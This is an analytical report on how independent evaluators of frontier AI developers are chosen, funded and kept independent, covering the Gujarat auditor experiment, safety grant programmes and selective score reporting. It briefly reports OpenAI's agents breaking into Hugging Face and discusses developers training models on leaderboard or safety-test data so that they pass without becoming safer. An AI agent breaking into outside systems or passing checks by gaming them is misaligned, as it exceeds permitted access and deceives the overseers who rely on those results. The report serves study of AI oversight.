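Time restricts what evaluators see almost as much as permission does. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They initially had two days at OpenAI, and six in total. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as much less reliable than human researchers. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security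 firm Suzu Labs argued that METR's six-person team at Anthropic would spend most of its time keeping up with a large company's documents. He sells security services and gave no data, but simple arithmetic supports his point. If 600 employees each wrote two pages a day relevant to safety, each of the six would have to read 200 pages a day before testing anything.

Evaluators should concentrate on the most dangerous models, as a developer might argue, but they could also examine a random sample. METR, for example, might spend four days a week on what looks most worrying and one on training runs or incidents chosen at random from a complete list. The random sample would give readers some idea of what the company's other runs and incidents are like.

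#### Whether it invites them again

Suppose a developer starts with 20 evaluators who all examine equally risky models. Ten are strict and report a serious problem 60% of the time, and ten are lenient and report one 20% of the time. The developer never invites back an evaluator who has reported a serious problem.

In the first round, 8 of the 20 evaluators (40%) report a serious problem. On average, four strict evaluators and eight lenient ones remain for the second round, when 4 of the 12 (33%) report one. In the third round, about 28% do. The models seem to be getting safer, although neither the models nor any evaluator has changed.

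Real evaluators might also soften their reports so that they are invited back, and this funding effect would add to the selection effect. The invented rule is extreme, but a developer could get a similar result by renewing its agreements with evaluators it finds "constructive" and letting the others lapse.

METR's record at Anthropic is evidence against the cynical view that companies shut out evaluators who criticise them. In May 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on how AI might speed up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and the wording of a survey about how staff used the models. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

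One case can't show how a company will behave in general. Dropping a well-known critic can embarrass a company more than keeping it, so an unknown evaluator would have less protection. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks with OpenAI are so short that both are waiting for its next decision almost from the start. Developers could remove some of this pressure by signing agreements for several years and having an independent person decide whether an evaluator had broken the rules.

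### How independent is METR?

METR does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, so unlike Accenture, it has no fee to lose at Anthropic if its findings are unfavorable. Its reported $71 million in funding commitments should also make it easier to turn down a developer's terms. But that is only about a fourteenth of what Accenture alone expects to invest over five years, and METR competes for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

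METR refuses fees but gets other support from developers. In an earlier statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it non-public access and free computing for research. It called its evaluations of that period informal pilots and said it wanted formal arrangements. The arrangement at Anthropic largely meets that goal, but a developer still decides whether to offer one.

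METR depends on access more than on money. If Anthropic withdrew its invitation, METR could still pay its staff, but they could no longer study Anthropic's unreleased models. METR would also lose influence, and perhaps some of the donors and recruits drawn by its access. Only a rule that stops developers from ending evaluations at will would fully remove this pressure, and that may require compulsory audits.

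SE Gyges argued in September 2026 that social ties also limit evaluators' independence. AI safety is a small field, so evaluators and developers' staff may have worked together, may share friends and may one day apply for jobs at each other's organizations. Financial disclosures would not show these ties. An evaluator who knows a developer's safety team well may also find it hard to believe that the team missed something obvious.

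Social ties to developers also bring knowledge. A former colleague may know which question an employee is avoiding, and METR's critical review in May shows that closeness doesn't prevent a negative verdict. Requiring evaluators who know nobody at the big developers would be unwise, because very few such people understand frontier models well enough to test them. A pool could instead add a reviewer from a distant field, such as aviation safety or accounting, to check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. It could also ask evaluators to declare recent jobs and job applications along with their income. Finding out how much social ties matter would require comparing reports on the same model by evaluators with and without such ties.

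### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

On the day that Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on what embedded evaluation needs in order to be credible. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The five conditions are:

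1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. Frontier developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them and don't make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and access. They can speak directly to the company's board and publish their evidence, with redactions only for specific interests such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time.
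4. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. The exceptions protect data about customers and other outsiders.

Accenture seems to fail the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic. Its fee alone would not disqualify it, because the condition forbids only payments that depend on the findings. This leaves a large gap, because an evaluator can receive the same fee for every report and still expect not to be hired again after a harsh one. The Gujarat experiment was designed to address this problem. The fourth condition partly closes the gap by requiring funding that continues after bad news.

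METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the fifth condition, though that condition makes no exception for model architecture. OpenAI's agreements fall well short of it. They do better on the second condition because the four organisations study quite different things, but four narrow assessments don't provide differing opinions on the same question. If only Apollo examines whether models act against their developers during internal use, no other organisation is in a position to dispute its findings.

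Several people from the evaluators, including Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later Transluce accepted much less access than the fifth condition requires. A limited look at OpenAI's tests is probably better than none, so accepting it wasn't hypocritical. But the decision illustrates what NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls a "lopsided power dynamic", because evaluators who can only accept or refuse the terms offered will often accept.

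A common standard could improve evaluators' bargaining position if enough of them refused to work on weaker terms. The Forum's AEF-1 standard requires adopters to work under terms meant to keep an evaluation credible. The letter lists three early uses: a Transluce evaluation on mental health, a METR report on frontier risks and SecureBio's published principles. A developer can still choose an evaluator that hasn't adopted the standard, so AEF-1 will protect evaluators only if readers give less weight to reports that don't follow it.

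### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a more drastic solution in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, required many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board, which could punish plants that exceeded the limits.

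The sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Working with the Board, the researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system that ran for two years. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Because the selection was random, the two groups should have been similar apart from the new rules.

The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't look for a lenient one or get rid of a strict one.
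- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

#### What happened to the reports

Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (the soot and dust in a plant's smoke), but when the independent technicians measured the same kind of plants, they found that 59% did.

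Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the rules changed how auditors behaved, and that the improvement didn't come only from the lottery replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

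In Gujarat, the same auditor reported differently under different terms of employment. This matters for AI because it separates the effect of funding from that of selection, and the two are hard to tell apart elsewhere. Choosing AI evaluators with a reputation for honesty may therefore be a poor substitute for giving them good terms of employment.

#### What happened to pollution

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make the median plant cleaner than about 58% of plants. This modest average reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants, whose owners had the most reason to fear the regulator.

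The reductions show that the auditors' honesty had practical consequences. But if the Board had ignored the reports or had no legal powers, the plants might have carried on as before, even with truthful auditors.

#### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The improvement could have come mainly from random assignment, because auditors no longer had to please anyone to be hired again. It could have come from the higher fee, since an auditor who is paid too little may save money by inventing readings. Fear of the re-checks could also have been the main cause. If so, auditors chosen by the plants might have been nearly as honest under the same checks.

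The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, so one can compare the year without it to the year with it, but that comparison wasn't randomized either. By the second year, auditors had more experience with the system and knew that the re-checks were real, so they might have become more accurate without the bonus.

To separate the effects of each part, researchers would need a larger experiment with more groups. For example, one group of plants could choose their auditors but face re-checks, while another could be randomly assigned auditors without re-checks. Until someone runs such an experiment, a pool that copies only the central payment may not get the same result.

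### What carries over to AI

The effect would probably run in the same direction for AI evaluation, since an evaluator that wants to be invited back has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat did. Anthropic itself says that direct payment shouldn't be permanent. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because Gujarat's old system was so corrupt that it had a lot of room for improvement. A group like METR, which publishes its methods and takes no fees, starts from a much better position.

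A lottery also needs enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had many certified auditors who could take the same kind of reading, whereas only a few organisations can assess whether a frontier model hides its intentions. Reuters reports that developers have discussed preventing evaluators from working at two companies at once. If a pool had three evaluators and five developers, such a rule would leave two developers without an evaluator.

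A pool could avoid this by checking each evaluator's competence and security once, then drawing lots among those qualified for a particular subject. Two qualified groups would be enough for a draw, and rotating them every year would stop a developer from keeping its favourite. Evaluators would have to declare conflicts of interest before the draw, so that the pool could rule out pairings such as Accenture with Anthropic. New evaluators would still face the costs of entering the pool, but they would no longer need a developer's goodwill to get their first job.

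Re-checks might be the easiest part to copy. If a second team repeats a random 20% of an evaluator's tests, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that they include at least one of five serious failures the evaluator left out, and an 89% chance if it left out ten. These odds assume that a second test would reliably find the same failure. A model may behave differently each time, so the second team would have to repeat each test many times and compare failure rates. Re-checks can catch misreported results, but they can't show whether the tests measure the right thing. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the specific settings tested.

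That limitation matters more for AI than it did in Gujarat, where everybody agreed on what to measure and what the legal limit was. An embedded evaluator has to decide what to look for, and a pool that paid only for results another team could reproduce might discourage the open-ended investigation that makes working inside a developer worthwhile. The bonus for accuracy would be especially risky, because it would suit counting how often a safeguard fails but be poorly suited to judging whether a company's managers take warnings seriously.

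Central payment doesn't require a new law if developers agree to it. Each could pay a fixed sum into a pool for several years in advance, with no right to a refund after a bad report. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that banks don't choose their examiners. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could run a lottery and a common fund, but its founders are three of the developers it would assess, so they would have to give up control of the lottery and the fund.

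Even then, the developers would have agreed to take part, unlike the plants in Gujarat. The Board required audits of every plant of a certain kind, so the experiment included the worst polluters. A voluntary lottery would make reports on its members more honest but would do nothing about the developers that stayed out.

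## Does the make-up of a fund change what gets studied?

The companies behind the AI Safety Fund have probably influenced what it pays for, but nobody has shown that the fund changed what the wider field studies. Its 11 grants of December 2025 went mostly to work on biological threats, cyberattacks and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). None went to work on bias, misinformation or the effects of chatbots on their users. AI companies also publish little on some of these subjects, though universities don't publish much more. The evidence that sponsors can influence what researchers study is stronger in medicine and tobacco research.

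### How a topic gets funded

Contributors set a fund's scope, the fund publishes a call for proposals that lists topics, researchers decide whether to apply, and reviewers choose among the proposals. A topic can drop out at any of these steps.

Suppose 100 teams want to study AI-assisted weapons and another 100 want to study how chatbots affect their users. A fund's call lists only weapons topics, though it says other ideas are welcome. Forty of the weapons teams apply, but only five of the others do, because most think an unlisted topic has little chance. Reviewers then fund 20% of the applicants from each group, which gives eight grants for weapons research and one for research on chatbot users. Because the reviewers treated both groups equally, an audit of their scores would find no bias.

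Contributors can influence a fund without seeing any proposals. The AI Safety Fund stated in its calls for proposals that it was independent of its funders and that criticism of them would not rule out a proposal. But when the fund began, Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) said the fund would draw on the expertise of the Frontier Model Forum's member companies. An older Forum page describes the fund's mission as "aligned with the mandate" of the Forum, which concentrates on biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar threats. A harsh critic of OpenAI could win a grant, but only for work on a subject the fund wanted studied.

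### What the AI Safety Fund asked for and chose

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the fund's 2024 terms limited support to research on deployed versions of state-of-the-art, general-purpose models. This excluded unreleased models and those that developers used only internally. The limit also didn't ensure that funded research would cover what happens after release, because a team can test a deployed chatbot in a laboratory without learning anything about the people who use it.

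The first grants paid for ways to test models. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two of the results, SecureBio's set of 322 questions on practical virology and a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats by the firm Nemesys Insights.

Three calls for proposals followed in late 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP: Biosecurity AI Research* (2024) and *RFP: Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024) offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project. *RFP: AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024) offered up to $500,000 for work on agents and on detecting synthetic content (images, video, recordings or text produced by AI).

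The calls were somewhat broader than the earlier terms. All three welcomed other topics within their domain, and the biosecurity call included specialised biological design tools and safeguards for open-weight models. However, every project had to finish within a year, which is long enough to build a test of dangerous knowledge but too short to find out whether people lose skills after relying on a chatbot for several years. In the heart-drug affair, funding for quick measurements similarly helped to hide a danger that took longer to appear.

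The table sorts the 11 grants that the Frontier Model Forum announced in December 2025 by subject, going by their titles.

| Subject | Grants | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | 4 | California Institute of Technology, Faculty AI, FutureHouse, SecureBio |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |
| Behaviour and oversight of agents | 3 | Apollo Research, Institute for Decentralized AI, University of Toronto |
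| Attacks on language models in general | 1 | FAR.AI |

Some projects could go in more than one row, since SecureBio and the Illinois team are both testing agents. But no title mentions synthetic content, although the fund asked for proposals on it. Perhaps few teams proposed work on it, or their proposals were weak. The Forum's announcement doesn't break the proposals down by subject, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap came from the applicants or the reviewers.

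Most of the other gaps come from the calls for proposals, which left out discrimination, copyright, jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots, and whether developers keep their safety promises. One might suspect the donors of avoiding subjects that could embarrass them. The main wrongdoer in an AI-assisted cyberattack is usually an outside attacker, whereas a study of addictive chatbots would examine a product that may be working as its developer intended.

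Still, the fund's chosen subjects carry risks for its donors. If SecureBio finds that an agent can carry out dangerous biological tasks, a developer might have to delay a release. Fear of bad publicity also can't explain every gap. None of the 11 titles is on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, though such research threatens no company's sales.

The choice of research topics may also affect later evaluations. Apollo, SecureBio and Faculty all later became embedded evaluators at OpenAI or Anthropic. They had relevant experience before these grants, but a fund that keeps paying for the same specialisms will leave developers with few qualified evaluators in other fields.

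### Do other funds choose differently?

The AI Safety Fund and the British government's Alignment Project share several company donors but pay for very different research. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that also backs the Alignment Project, lists 11 fields in its call for proposals, including cryptography, complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and interpretability. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, a project must help either to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions or to design systems that don't attempt them. The Institute also accepts ideas outside its list.

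The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has funded the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. It has also funded Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the results of training more predictable. Neither project would have fitted easily into the AI Safety Fund's calls for proposals.

The UK AI Security Institute published the Alignment Project's original list of subjects in 2025 and OpenAI joined in February 2026, so OpenAI's money cannot explain the list. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says its contribution doesn't influence how the project selects research and only increases the number of projects it can support. Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the start, so they had more opportunity to influence the list. The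 Institute says it deliberately chose areas it thinks safety researchers underrate.

The contrast suggests that who runs a fund can matter as much as who pays for it. But the Alignment Project's two questions leave out most of the harms to users that the AI Safety Fund's calls also leave out.

Funders without AI companies behind them can be just as narrow. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, an autumn 2026 call run with Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. It includes political questions that neither company-backed fund covered, such as how to help the great powers coordinate, but it doesn't focus on harm to chatbot users either.

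| Programme | Who pays | What it studies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | AI companies and philanthropists | Biological threats, cyberattacks, agents, synthetic content |
| Alignment Project | Governments, AI companies and philanthropists | Control and alignment, with much theoretical work |
| Middle Powers call | Astralis, with Macroscopic Ventures | Policy and international coordination |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | British government | Risks to infrastructure and public services |
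| Tinker grants | One AI company | Safety of open-weight models |

The British government's grants come closest to filling the gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 awards of up to £200,000 for research on protecting systems such as healthcare, transport and financial markets.

The Tinker grants have the clearest link between a contributor's business and what gets studied. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 for safety research on open-weight models, and the company had just released two of its own. It pays in credits for its own product, Tinker, so a researcher couldn't spend the grant on testing a rival's closed model.

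These five programmes differ in size, purpose and management as well as in who funds them, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of company money. A larger comparison would need to sort hundreds of grants or papers by subject.

### What companies publish themselves

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison, though of the research companies publish rather than the research they fund. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author from one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington).

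To find the papers on safety and reliability, the researchers first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing", which removed about half. An AI model then rejected about two-thirds of the rest, leaving 1,178. A model also sorted these into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

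On this measure, safety made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. Company work increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, with little on policy or on how products affect people once in use. The researchers conclude that only universities now pay attention to ethics and bias. Company papers also had more influence, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each receiving more citations for safety work than any of the six universities.

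Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight areas they considered risky. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The difference is small, and dividing their counts by each group's total output shows that the university share is not always higher.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Universities, per 1,000 papers | Companies, per 1,000 papers |
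|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Companies published much less on medicine and misinformation for their size, but about twice as much on accuracy, which includes false statements that a model presents as fact. Companies and universities both published very little on "behaviour", which covers persuasion, flattery and addictive features, and no paper dealt with addiction or with relationships between people and chatbots. Since universities neglected these topics too, company ownership does not seem to be the only reason.

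#### Problems with the comparison

Some of the counts include many unrelated papers. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers were about safety, so a paper on using AI to predict share prices could count as research on a risky area. Each paper could go in only one of eight categories, and several papers on flattery by chatbots went under alignment, which the researchers define as work done before deployment. Part of the apparent neglect of deployed products therefore comes from how they defined the categories. They also name three different OpenAI models as the classifier in different places, which would make the sorting hard to repeat.

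The data also have gaps. The researchers didn't collect papers from Meta's website. They recorded only 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's papers, and that count omits an alignment paper with about 13,000 citations.

A company may study a problem and publish nothing. Strauss and colleagues note that companies are keeping more findings internal and that Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Unpublished research could make companies look less interested in harm to users than they are, but the public can't learn from it. A study with a university address may also have had company funding.

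The researchers attribute the gaps to both commercial incentives and concern about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Counting papers can't separate these explanations. Philanthropists may also worry about existential risk, so their funding could produce the same gaps without any company's involvement. One of the study's funders, the McGovern Foundation, also gave money to the AI Safety Fund.

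### Newer studies

None of the newer studies settles whether funding changed the research agenda. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the claim that company safety research favours pre-deployment work but adds little evidence. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that researchers overlook addiction and the loss of skills. It lists corporate incentives and industry's hold on academic research among five causes, though its authors say the list rests heavily on their own perception.

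*Whose Safety?* (2026) has better data on how research subjects changed. Interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Work on threats and on attacking, defending and controlling models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical area, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, which gives some support to the Alignment Project's claim that safety researchers neglect theory.

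The AI Safety Fund can't have caused most of this change, since it made its first grants in 2024. *Whose Safety?* links the change to the spread of chatbots, which gave researchers new systems to attack and protect. In the same study, papers on fairness stayed near 40% of those on AI ethics. That gives some reason to doubt that interest in bias has collapsed, though it doesn't show whether ethics kept its share of AI research as a whole.

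*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) comes closer to the question in one respect, because it sorts papers by funder rather than by their authors' employers. It found that papers with Big Tech funding had higher citation impact and were more insular in what they cited, but it did not measure which safety problems they addressed.

The closest evidence on which subjects get studied comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of the published research it examined had ties to industry. These ties were especially common in studies of people sharing misinformation and rare in studies of how the platforms work. The authors worry that industry directs attention to users' choices and away from platform design.

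By contrast, companies published relatively few AI papers on misinformation. The same subject can help companies in one industry and threaten those in another, depending on who gets blamed. A fund's list of topics is therefore only weak evidence of its donors' motives.

### Stronger evidence from medicine and tobacco

Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (2018). Nineteen compared research topics across sponsors and showed that industry tended to favour products and activities that companies could sell. Ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsorship could influence priorities.

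The remaining seven studies are the most revealing because they used companies' internal documents. They describe how companies tried to reshape whole fields by promoting topics that supported their legal and political positions. Without such documents, it is hard to tell a deliberate strategy from an ordinary interest in one's own products, and outsiders have no comparable documents from the AI funds' donors.

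The Council for Tobacco Research shows how such a strategy can work through a shared fund. American cigarette companies founded it in 1954, under another name, after studies had linked smoking to cancer. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades. A board of outside scientists reviewed its ordinary grants, but the companies' lawyers helped choose some "special projects" that bypassed the board. Much of the money went to basic research on the biology of disease. Some of this research was excellent, but it did little to establish how dangerous cigarettes were. The companies could then tell the public that they were paying for research and that the question remained open. In 2006, US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades, partly through the Council.

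Independent reviewers and sound studies therefore don't protect a fund from agenda bias. But unlike the Council, the AI Safety Fund pays people to find out whether its donors' products are dangerous, at least in the areas it covers. The Frontier Model Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio are also funding a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices with biological work, which a tobacco-style fund would have had little reason to pay for. An independent board of biosafety and security experts will decide when to release the results.

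The Cochrane review of drug and device studies can't show whether sponsors bias the choice of what gets studied, because Lundh and colleagues compared the studies' findings, not their research questions.

### Does a narrow fund displace other work?

A narrow fund does little harm if it adds research that nobody would otherwise have done, but more if it draws people or money away from neglected subjects. Suppose a field produces 20 studies a year on weapons and 20 on harm to users, and a new fund raises the number on weapons to 30. The fund does more harm if the number on harm to users falls as a result.

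| Case | Studies of weapons | Studies of harm to users | Users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fund | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| The fund adds ten studies | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Four of the ten replace studies of users | 30 | 16 | 35% |

The share of work on users falls in both cases, even though the fund displaced nothing in the first. *Whose Safety?* also reports percentages, so a subject's falling share there doesn't prove that researchers abandoned it.

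A fund is more likely to displace other research where skilled people are scarce. Money can arrive within months, but training someone to test an AI model's knowledge of virology takes years, so a fund may at first move existing experts between projects. Donors can also displace research by shifting their money. For example, if the Packard Foundation would otherwise have paid for research on chatbots and children, its gift to the AI Safety Fund displaced that research even if no scientist changed subject. The fund's offer to pass strong applications to other philanthropists could bring in extra money, but mostly for subjects named in its own calls for proposals.

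The AI Safety Fund is probably too small to have displaced much research across the whole field. If each of the 11 grants led to three papers, the total would be 33, compared with the 1,178 that Strauss and colleagues found at only 11 institutions. The effect could be much larger in a small specialism such as AI and biology.

#### Do companies know which problems are urgent?

Companies might also choose narrow subjects because their records of how people use their models, and of what goes wrong, show which dangers are growing. Some experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, but the study also stresses the value of industry's large-scale data and skilled researchers. The AI Safety Fund's record gives this argument some support, since the fund asked for research on AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2024, 20 months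 before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A company that knows about a problem may not want outsiders to study it. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies best placed to monitor deployed products also have financial and reputational reasons to play down what they find. One way to test for this would be to compare the problems a company's own staff investigate with those it pays outsiders to study. If a developer has a large internal team working on emotional dependence but never funds outside research on it, the gap can't be explained by the company being unaware of the problem.

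A new grant programme may not be enough to fill such a gap, because the companies own the necessary data. A university team can test a chatbot with invented questions, but it can't see whether real users come to depend on the chatbot. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of usage records and accredited auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements. Without similar access, a fund that asked for research on dependence might get few good proposals and wrongly conclude that nobody was interested.

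#### How to find out

The best way to measure displacement would be to compare researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, as Bol and colleagues did for later funding. If 40 narrow winners published ten papers in total on harm to users over the next three years, and 40 narrow losers also published ten, the grants probably displaced nothing. If the losers published 25, the grants probably drew the winners away from about 15 papers. This comparison would miss any money that donors had moved from other causes. Measuring that would require comparing the donors' giving before and after they joined the fund.

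Neither fund seems to have published such a comparison. The AI Safety Fund's 11 winners are too few to give a clear answer on their own. The Alignment Project has 60 winners and 41 shortlisted applicants who were not selected, and the Institute already knows who they are and what each proposed to study.

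## Can results from volunteers be corrected for what is missing?

Statisticians can correct volunteers' results only if they know what the volunteers left out and have good reason to think they can predict it. With about a dozen AI developers, they can usually give only a wide range of possible answers. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered four companies and can't support a figure for the whole industry. METR's November study of Anthropic's rate of progress leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative.

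### Publishing only the best score

Even a developer that joins can choose which results to submit. On Chatbot Arena, a website started in 2023, users enter a prompt and vote for one of two anonymous answers, and the votes determine each AI model's rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 2 million of these contests and covered 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten in early 2025, the start-up Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none.

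Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if every score was obtained honestly. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions, each with a true score of 1,200. The voting adds random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one version has a 93.3% chance of scoring below 1,215, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. So the best score is at least 15 points too high about half the time. The average excess is slightly larger, at 15.4 points, because the highest score occasionally includes a very large error.

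| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20 |

An error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these were the usual 95% margins, the standard deviation was about 10, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so publishing only the higher score would have gained the developer four places without any improvement in the model.

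If a developer reported how many versions it had tried, readers could subtract the expected excess, but only if the versions were equally good. If their true scores also varied with a standard deviation of 10, the best measured score would be about 22 points above the average version's true score, and only half of that would be luck. Subtracting all 22 points would underrate a model that really is better than the others. It is simpler to test the winner again and publish only the second score, which was not selected for being high. The developer must then release the version it tested, which Singh and colleagues say the Arena did not guarantee.

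Private tests can also help a developer train for the leaderboard. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer that could practice on a pool's safety tests might likewise pass them without making its model safer. Repeating the same questions would not reveal this, so evaluators would need new questions.

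How much Meta gained is unknown, because the researchers couldn't see the scores of its private versions. Their simulation doesn't settle the question either, because they say in one place that testing ten versions adds about 100 points and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they began the study because they thought the site was showing one of those models too rarely.

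The Arena's operators denied favouritism and said that every developer could submit more models. Singh and colleagues suspect that only some developers knew about private testing, which would explain why no academic laboratory used it. They recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. In the invented example, a limit of three would cut the average excess from 15.4 points to 8.5. Publishing every score would be better, because readers could also see the failed attempts.

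### Worst-case bounds

Publishing every score provides no information about developers that never submit a model. The economist Charles Manski popularised a cautious way to handle such missing results. The answer is calculated twice, first assuming that every missing result is as bad as possible, then that every one is as good as possible. The truth must lie between these two answers, which are called worst-case bounds.

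Suppose six of an industry's ten developers join a pool, and five of the six pass a safety test. The industry's pass rate could be anywhere from 50% (5 of 10), if all four outsiders would fail, to 90% (9 of 10), if all four would pass. The results can't show whether it is near the members' own rate of 83% or much lower. The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the developers are missing, so testing the same six members more thoroughly would not narrow it.

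An assumption about who joins can narrow the range, but the result depends on which assumption is made. If outsiders are no safer than members, as unravelling would predict, the industry's pass rate is between 50% and 83%. If members joined to deflect scrutiny and outsiders are at least as safe, the rate is between 83% and 90%.

Worst-case bounds also require limits on the values a result can take. A pass rate must fall between 0% and 100%, but a developer outside the pool could have had any number of safety incidents, so the industry's average has no upper bound. If one careless developer could cause a disaster, even a narrow range for the pass rate may not be enough, because people most need to know whether any developer fails and how badly. In the example, between one and five developers fail.

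Evaluators can narrow the range without assumptions by testing outsiders' public models, which usually requires no invitation. Suppose they test three of the four outsiders, and one passes. Six developers have then passed, three have failed and one is unknown, so the pass rate is between 60% and 70%. These tests wouldn't cover models that outsiders use only internally, but they would reveal more than any statistical correction based on members alone.

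### Reweighting

Reweighting gives extra weight to members that resemble the missing developers in a characteristic analysts know for every developer, such as size. For example, five of the same ten developers might be large and five small.

| Size | Developers in the industry | Members | Members that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Small | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Large developers make up two-thirds of the members but only half of the industry. Among members, all the large developers pass and half of the small ones do. Weighting each group by its share of the industry gives a pass rate of 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50%, or 75%, instead of the raw 83%.

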